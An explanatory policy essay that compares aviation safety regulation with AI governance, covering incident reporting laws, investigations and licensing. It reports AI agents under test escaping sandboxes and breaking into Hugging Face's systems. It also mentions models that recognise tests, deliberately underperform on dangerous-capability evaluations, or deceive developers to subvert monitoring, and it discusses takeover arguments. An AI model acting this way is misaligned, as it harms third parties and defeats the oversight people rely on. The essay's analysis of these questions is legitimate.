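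Congress could order the FAA to act. In February 2026, a Senate bill to require the equipment fell one vote short in the House, according to The Independent's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). The NTSB opposed the House's own bill because it did not fully implement the recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In, and House committees revised it with the NTSB's help in March. The House and Senate bills were still competing in late July, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026), and Congress left for its August recess without passing a final version.

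In this case, the FAA had the warning data and the NTSB investigated in detail, but neither was enough to get the main remedy adopted without a mandate like the one for terrain warnings.

### Incident reporting in hospitals

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting schemes long before anyone proposed them for AI. England and Wales set up a national system for reporting patient safety incidents in 2003. By the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year, roughly as many as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received in its first 48 years.

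Even so, hospital reporting systems missed most of the harm. Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital and found 110 in which an incident had harmed the patient. The hospital's reporting system had picked up six. In the United States, the health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems captured 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not think the missed events were reportable.

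A reporting system can miss most events and still reveal important hazards, as ASRS does. The more serious problem was how hospitals used the reports they had. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reporting led to changes in procedures, but little evidence that it improved patient outcomes. Carl Macrae, a researcher on safety and regulation, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had concentrated on collecting large numbers of reports and neglected investigation.

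England later copied aviation's investigators too. In 2017 it opened a national body to investigate health care incidents, under a former head of Britain's air accident investigation agency. The body didn't gain legal powers to compel evidence until 2023, twenty years after the reporting system began. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) makes a similar case for AI, arguing that those who govern AI safety need to learn from air crash investigators.

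### Databases and reporting laws for AI

The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began building about eight years ago, collects published accounts of harm involving AI. It depends on someone outside the company noticing the harm. A victim of deepfake fraud may go to the police or a journalist, but dangerous behaviour in a company's internal tests may have no victim to report it. Most ASRS reports, by contrast, come from the people who were at the controls. McGregor thinks the effort to collect safety data is probably stuck unless companies better integrate their legal and engineering departments.

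Reporting laws could cover incidents inside AI companies. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

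Under such a definition, United's 1974 near miss would not have been reportable, because nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company may not know whether an event meets the fourth test until someone has investigated it. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when no harm resulted.

The reports can be very short. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require logs or other data, according to an explainer that accompanies the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Reporting near misses is voluntary. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law sets no minimum standard for these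 assessments, so companies can reduce what they have to report by doing less assessment.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers more kinds of harm than SB 53 but also leaves out most near misses.

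Even a broad duty to report incidents is hard to apply without a clear threshold. Analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) note that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law that Congress passed in 2022. Reportable events are easier to identify in aviation, because a death or a badly damaged aircraft is usually obvious.

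These laws are closer to aviation's compulsory accident notifications than to ASRS, because the company reports and no individual gets a penalty waived. Some proposals would make reporting more confidential. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that they don't risk punishment for finding a problem. LawAI urges technical staff to press their employers to report near misses voluntarily to the state and trusted outside experts.

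A closer copy of ASRS would let individual engineers report to a neutral body. But governments do not license AI engineers, so there is no license suspension to waive in return for a report. Engineers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets, so they would need protection from both. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Removing names would also protect anonymity less than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while only a few companies build frontier models, and a detailed description of an unreleased model could identify both the company and the team.

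### Who could investigate an AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena thought the state laws arguably did not require the incident to be reported, and LawAI thought it probably did not qualify under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and later invited outside reviewers to examine it.

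Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their review. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered. The reviewers interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so they could not query it either. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

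The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. An NTSB investigation would treat such questions as central. The material was also too much for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident.

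METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. It says OpenAI was forthcoming, provided more data on request, and made no redactions important to those conclusions other than those the report notes. But METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and what they could see. An investigator with legal powers would not depend on being invited back.

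Arnold and Llerena proposed such an investigator in The Guardian on September 8, 2026, in an article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They want a federal agency modelled on the NTSB, and the agency could still bring in experts such as METR.

| | METR's review | NTSB | Arnold and Llerena's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an investigation | OpenAI's invitation | A civil aviation accident | Clear triggers |
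| Access to evidence | What OpenAI agrees to provide | Subpoenas, and a duty on operators to preserve evidence | Power to compel documents and testimony |
| Scope | Dates and questions agreed with OpenAI | Causes of the accident and wider safety problems | Limited to the incident |
| Confidential information | OpenAI may redact it | Legal protection for trade secrets, with exceptions | Legal protection for certain information |

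A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are already looking into the incident, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Some of these bodies can compel evidence, but the commission and the attorneys general mainly enforce the law, which gives a company reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined the subcommittee's invitation to testify, according to its chairman, cited by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

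Nguyen and colleagues fear that an inquiry focused on "rogue" agents would distract from management's decisions and how the company designed its tests. Air accident investigators face a similar risk when a pilot makes an error, and they routinely examine training, equipment and supervision as well. An AI investigator would need access to internal decisions as well as to models and transcripts.

Investigative powers would not ensure that anyone adopted the recommended changes. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could investigate an incident and then require AI providers to strengthen their security. That would avoid the kind of deadlock that followed the Washington collision. But companies might be less open with an investigator that could impose costly changes, and the agency might later have to judge its own orders.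 Aviation avoids this conflict by leaving the orders to the FAA. No US agency has comparable authority to set safety rules for frontier models, so an AI version of the NTSB would have to address most of its recommendations to the companies or to Congress.

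## What the aviation record implies for AI: trial and error or licensing

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave the best-known version of the view that AI will become safe as airliners did. In a 2023 TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*), he said it took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" to make airliners safe. He was responding to the fear that developers might switch on a superintelligent system, get it slightly wrong and lose control at once. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on it without a test flight, which nobody would do.

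TIME's editors added a note saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, puts the death toll of all civil aviation at about 185,000.

LeCun's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Early jet airliners were dangerous, and engineers made them very safe over decades by finding and fixing faults.
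2. AI is a similar engineering problem, in which faults will appear while the damage they can do is still limited.
3. AI will therefore become safe in the same way.

In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun says mistakes with AI may harm some people, as cars and airplanes have, "but will not wipe out humanity".

Yann LeCun still compares AI to jets in his recent statements, but he now adds a condition. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that AI development is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, iNews24). Safety standards for jets are legal requirements, so this version of the comparison no longer supports leaving safety to engineers.

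LeCun also told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". But many air crashes were preventable too, and it is still unclear whether anyone will make AI developers take the precautions.

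### Choosing a technology that turned out safe

Airliners are a favourable example because they stayed in use, so generalising from them introduces survivorship bias. People who warned that passenger airships were dangerous were right, and airlines stopped flying them, so nobody now cites airships as evidence that dangerous technologies become safe. Anyone who draws comparisons only from technologies still in wide use will find that the early warnings were usually exaggerated.

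Jet aviation has its own example in Concorde, a supersonic airliner that made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003 and had one fatal crash, or 20 per million flights (Downer 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. A single crash is weak evidence for that. Jets worldwide had about 1.5 hull losses per million flights during much of Concorde's career, and at that rate an ordinary jet would have had a 7 percent chance of at least one hull loss in 50,000 flights. Concorde was probably more dangerous than other jets, but nobody can tell by how much from its record.

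A defender of LeCun can reply that the argument holds even if airliners are atypical, provided people find faults, fix what they can and give up designs they can't fix, as they did with the airship. This is a good reply for any technology that people can withdraw after it fails.

### Failures that leave nobody to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligent AI could not be made safe by trial and error. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers can observe and correct failures until a system becomes able to kill everyone, but could not recover from even one failure after that.

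They think no test before the dividing point reproduces the conditions after it. A weaker AI has no realistic chance of taking over, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it had one. In the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, readers quote an online supplement to the book. The supplement compares this to trying to find out how a co-worker would behave as the real dictator of a country by making him the mock dictator of a town, where the residents can still stop him.

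Experience with earlier systems may not be enough either. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe that failed on its way to Mars. Engineers had learned from previous probes, and without that knowledge the mission might have failed sooner. But Mars Observer differed from its predecessors, and nobody could bring it back for repair.

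An AI alignment researcher gives the best reply in the comments on *A non-review*. The researcher argues that developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. If models were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret, some would do it clumsily and get caught. There would be no warning only if models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks a catastrophe is possible, but that humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all" before it happened.

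The post *A non-review* also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of choosing their examples selectively. They describe accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came back.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, several readers point out that Yudkowsky argues developers won't learn enough from weaker systems, not that they'll learn nothing. A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

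The Hugging Face incident fits the more hopeful account so far. Agents did something seriously wrong and people found out. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* That is roughly what happens after an air crash. But those agents had no prospect of taking over, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen with a system that could. The aviation record can't settle that question, because no air crash has ever threatened the people responsible for learning from it.

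### Stable designs and fast-changing models

Downer's work raises a different problem for LeCun, one that applies to ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones. No test can run long enough to confirm the one-in-a-billion target, so engineers combine shorter tests with calculations. Downer argues that neither can be accurate enough to justify such a figure. Tests never match real conditions exactly. Pressure tests on the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, did not reveal the stress at the corners of its windows, and two aircraft were lost. The FAA tests engines by firing dead birds into them, but experts still disagree about the number, species and speed of the birds.

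Yet jetliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to regulators relying in practice on how similar aircraft have performed in service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so old data remain relevant and the lesson of one crash still applies to the next model. Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials promised large savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up enough service data, so Downer thinks confidence in aircraft shouldn't carry over to them.

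AI is poorly placed to learn from experience as aviation did, because developers replace their leading models within months and the new ones can do things the old ones couldn't. An engineer who has studied the 737 for ten years can expect the next 737 to behave in much the same way, but nobody has ten years of experience with anything like a current frontier model.

The contrast has limits, because successive models often share training methods and some remedies don't depend on the model. A sandbox that one model can't escape may also hold the next, at least until a model is good enough at hacking to break it. Downer's objection is strongest against predictions about how a new model will behave when people use it in new ways.

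Showing that an accident rate is low takes a lot of service data. If accidents happen independently at a rate *r* per departure, the chance of having none in *n* departures is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r* takes about 3/*r* departures without an accident. For a rate of 0.1 per million, that is 30 million departures, or about 11 months of flying by all the jets in Boeing's data. If one fatal accident happens along the way, it takes about 47 million.

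A new aircraft type would have to fly for far longer before its own record could show that it was safe. If airlines had 500 of them, each making five flights a day, they would take 33 years to reach 30 million departures. Regulators can't wait that long, which is why the record of earlier aircraft matters so much.

### What an AI accident rate would count

A popular AI model could accumulate uses much faster. At 100 million conversations a day, it would pass 30 million in about seven hours. That total would mean little, however, until someone decided what counts as an accident and what counts as exposure.

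In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on aircraft collision avoidance and other high-stakes systems, says that aviation defines safety in physical terms, while what counts as safe for AI depends on the application. An AI accident might be a death after bad medical advice, a fraud carried out with a cloned voice, or an agent breaking into another company's computers. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, so a definition like aviation's would exclude it. Causes are also harder to establish than in aviation, because someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice might have found the same advice elsewhere.

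Exposure is also hard to measure, because a one-line question about a recipe and an agent working overnight on a company's servers could each count as one use. A developer could then lower its accident rate by attracting more recipe questions, just as airlines could lower their accident rate per mile by flying longer routes. The uses also aren't independent, because every copy of a model has the same faults.

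The risk of losing control of AI may be better measured per new model than per conversation, since each model is in effect a new design. Counting this way leaves very little data. By the 3/*r* formula, 60 releases without a catastrophe would show only that the risk was below 5 percent per release, assuming later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

AI systems with a single task can avoid these problems. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Miles are an obvious measure of exposure, crashes are fairly easy to identify, and human drivers on the same roads provide a comparison. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is large.

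Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three from a fleet that was no safer. Waymo's engineers also work under supervision. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure.

### The case for licensing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws the opposite lesson from aviation. His essay of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues for regulating frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. The reasoning runs as follows:

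1. Airliners are very useful but can kill many people if their designs are bad, so governments require approval before airlines may carry passengers in them.
2. Frontier models are now useful and dangerous in a similar way.
3. Governments should therefore require tests of frontier models, and should be able to block or reverse their release.

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only for risks in those four areas, and the proposal includes protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to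 protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

The argument for licensing AI depends on certification having helped make flying safe, but the evidence is better for particular requirements, such as terrain warnings, than for certification as a whole.

Amodei himself limits the analogy. He writes that the most powerful AI systems may at some point, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear materials that could be turned into weapons than like airplanes. They would then threaten humanity and not just public safety, and might need stricter rules, though he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

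The change would affect what governments control as well as how strictly they control it. An aviation regulator approves a product and lets airlines buy as many as they like, whereas nuclear controls restrict who may have the materials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control fissile material. The review also describes failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

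### Delay, capture and competition

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn reports his objections that developers would have to queue for approval of their models, and that China would gain an advantage because it would not accept the same constraints. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to shut out competitors that can't afford to comply.

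Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the measures it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. This partly answers the charge, but Anthropic would still have more say over the tests than companies that haven't been founded yet. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while tightly regulating nuclear material.

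None of this fully solves the problem of delay. Aviation rules can take years to take effect. The deadline for fitting better terrain warnings to existing aircraft came more than nine years after the crash near Cali. Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine, saying that approval typically takes seven to eight years and that AI-designed drugs could overwhelm the system. A process that slow would be useless for models that last a few months. Exempting less capable models would shorten the queue, but regulators would still need to finish each test in weeks.

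AI regulators would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new test. Aviation has never fully solved this problem. Downer notes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can't define exactly which changes to an aircraft count as a "light modification", so they rely heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. The 737 MAX showed what can happen when that judgement is poor. AI developers can retrain a model, give it new tools or let it work unsupervised for longer, and any of these changes could make earlier test results out of date.

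Competition doesn't always lead companies to cut safety. Will Hunt's 2020 study for the University of California, Berkeley, examined how aviation was adopting AI. According to Gupta's (2020) summary, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt interviewed practitioners and found little evidence that competitive pressure would override safety. Companies were using AI first for less critical jobs such as maintenance and route planning. Hunt described a gentle "race to the top" in safety standards. Strong objections from airlines led Airbus to withdraw an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's.

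Hunt's findings were preliminary and came from an industry that already had strict regulators. A crash at one airline also frightens passengers away from the others, so competitors have a reason to care about one another's safety. The study therefore weakens Sacks's objection more than it supports LeCun, because it is better evidence that companies can compete under strict safety rules than that AI companies would behave well without them.

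### What a passed test would show

Airworthiness tests predict failures well largely because engineers can check them against decades of service records. AI tests have no such record. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas a wing behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Some AI tests are still informative. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test, that shows it can do so, even without a service history. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI concluded that it posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules, Kahn reports. A regulator could block a model on such evidence. Failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have tried the right approach.

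A fixed list of tests can also direct attention to the wrong risks. Amodei says that under Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, minor requirements can easily end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are harder to change than a company's own rules, which it can revise fairly quickly.

The United States has no law that requires government approval to release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About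 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The FAA publishes its certification standards for aircraft, so a manufacturer knows in advance what a design must achieve. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law by December 4.
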